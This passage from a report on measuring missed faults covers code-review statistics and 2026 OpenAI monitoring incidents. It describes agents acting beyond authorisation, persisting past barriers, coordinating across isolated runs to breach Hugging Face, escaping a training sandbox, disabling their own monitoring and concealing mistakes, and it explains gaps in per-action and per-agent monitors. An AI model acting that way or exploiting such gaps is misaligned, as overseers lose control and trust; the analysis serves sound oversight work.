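Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they left one in the code. If a company had sent only approvals rated 3 or lower to a second reviewer, that reviewer would have seen nine of those 43. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

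Activity was a poor guide too. The table follows the silent-defect tasks from the first extra check to the repair.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant to the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced output that revealed the defect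 but didn't realize what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the code after finding the defect, so requiring a minimum reviewing time might help less than one would expect from these figures. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success.

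A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the other three, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain part of that increase.

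The company can't assume that its own reviewers would also have a catch rate of 39%. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends on which defects were chosen. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than in normal work, which may have made people suspicious. But nothing important depended on the code, and one participant said he would have checked more carefully if it had. Seeding faults in the company's own queue would avoid both problems.

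### Estimating the faults nobody saw

Suppose the company gives 300 approved changes, chosen at random, to expert reviewers, who find no faults. If a share *p* of all approved changes were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when *p* exceeds about 1%, so the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of approved changes are faulty. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

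This assumes that the experts notice every fault they see. If they notice only a share *s*, the bound becomes

*p* ≤ 3 / (300 × *s*),

which is 2% if they find half of the faults. If they did only as well as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did on silent defects, it would be about 2.5%. The company's original aim was to have a serious fault in fewer than one in 500 approved changes. To support that, it would need about 1,500 checked changes with no serious faults, or 3,000 if the experts find half. A single fault among the 1,500 would raise the bound from 0.2% to about 0.32%.

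Finding no faults in a sample of approved changes doesn't show that the scheme catches faults. If 1% of all changes are faulty, then 1% of approved changes are faulty even under a scheme that approves everything. To put an upper bound of 1% on the share of faults that the scheme misses, the company needs the scheme to catch 300 out of 300 faulty changes. It can create these by deliberately adding faults to changes, but the bound then applies only to faults like the ones it added.

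The company can also estimate how many faults it has missed by comparing two independent searches of the same changes. Suppose the scheme finds 40 faults, a separate review finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults. The review found 20 of the scheme's 40, or half. If it finds half of all faults, its 30 must be half of the total, so the total is about 60:

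total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

By this estimate, ten faults are still unseen, and the scheme has caught about two thirds of the total. Chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of about ten, so the number of unseen faults could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20.

The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same kind of fault. Suppose the changes also contain 30 faults in how files interact, and neither the scheme nor the reviewers can detect any of them. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 90. Two models trained on similar data may well miss the same faults, and so may the scheme and a reviewer who has read its report first. If the two searches specialise in different faults, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. The company should use searches that work in different ways, such as a critic and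 a team that tries to break the finished program, and treat the estimate as a minimum if it suspects that both searches miss the same faults.

### What monitoring found at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has published several accounts of how it monitors its own models at work. One, from March 2026, describes a system that watched its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the system reviewed sessions after they ended, so it could not interrupt an agent, and sent suspicious ones to people. According to Blockchain News, the system had analysed tens of millions of sessions in five months. None had triggered an alert at the highest severity, and about 1,000 had triggered one at moderate severity, many of them in deliberate tests.

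Zero top-severity alerts in ten million sessions would put an upper bound of 0.3 per million on the rate of such alerts. But if the monitor recognised only one severe case in a hundred, the bound on severe cases would be 30 per million, or as many as 300 in those ten million sessions. The number of sessions is much less informative if the monitor's catch rate is unknown.

#### A model that kept going

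OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI ran the usual tests on it before giving some staff access. In use, the model did things that the tests hadn't captured. For example, it published the results of an experiment on a public website, although it had been instructed to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI noticed because access was limited and monitored, and it withdrew the model.

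Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier, while this one often kept trying. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The model was also worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, which short tests would not reveal.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. It then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gives no numbers. Because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, the rerun is closer to a development test than to a test on new data. One missed action was a command that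 would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out. An evaluator should rate the severity of a miss by what the action could have done as well as by what it did.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. This avoids stopping useful work after every false alarm, but makes the scheme depend on a person who wants the task finished. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues are a reason to test how often users approve sessions that should have been stopped.

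#### The Hugging Face incident

By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the weeks since it restored access, but this finding covered only the use it was monitoring. Earlier that month, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in the evaluations where the incident began.

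OpenAI's technical report from August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in an independent investigation published in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

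The evaluation relied on the assumptions that the environment would contain the agents and that each agent was working alone. A monitor that reviews each agent's record separately could miss coordination between runs, which would also undermine the safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that its staff could have stopped the agents in time, which is plausible with that much warning. But OpenAI built the current system after the incident, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. A replay also can't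 show how staff would have responded. Agents are supposed to attack systems in a cybersecurity evaluation, so whoever received the alarm would have had to recognise that these attacks had gone outside the test.

#### Faster alarms, and sampling what the first layer passes

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring and set time limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after a concern surfaces, even if everyone meets the targets. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

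In September, a model found a way onto the internet from a training environment that was meant to be isolated. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen its security. This is better evidence than the replay, because nobody had arranged the case and the staff had to respond to it as it happened. But it is a single success, and we can't tell from it how many other cases the monitors missed.

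NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which activation probes screen activity first, and anything suspicious goes to an AI reviewer and then to an investigating agent. To look for activity the probes missed, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what they didn't flag. Activity from internal coding and from training the most advanced models goes straight to the reviewer.

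A random sample of the sessions that the probes pass can be used to estimate how many problems they miss. Suppose the probes pass two million sessions, the reviewer examines 100,000 of them, and investigators confirm four problems. Because the reviewer examined one in 20 sessions, the estimate is 80 problems, with a 95% range of about 20 to 200. This excludes problems that the reviewer also misses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists further checks on the monitors, including simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard.

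Monitoring can also fail because an agent interferes with it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October in which agents weakened monitoring during routine coding work. The company's seeded faults should therefore include changes that affect the review system.

Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems misbehave. OpenAI published six in September, covering concealed mistakes, invented data and actions without permission. As Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes, the company said they didn't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Six reports could come from six incidents or six hundred, and a company that monitors more closely may publish more reports even as its models improve. Comparing two developers would require knowing how much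 activity each one monitored and how it chose what to publish.

### A release that testing stopped

Tests before release can still catch serious problems. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company held Astra back because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

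A model that exceeds its authority in a test has shown that it can do so, even if the tasks were artificial. If it had passed, evaluators would not have known whether it had recognised the tests. However, nobody can say how much harm the decision prevented.

The result also had consequences because OpenAI was willing to delay a product. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. When the programmer's company sets the pass mark for each stage, it should also name who has the authority to hold the critic back. Otherwise the people who want to launch the critic may be the ones judging whether its failures matter.
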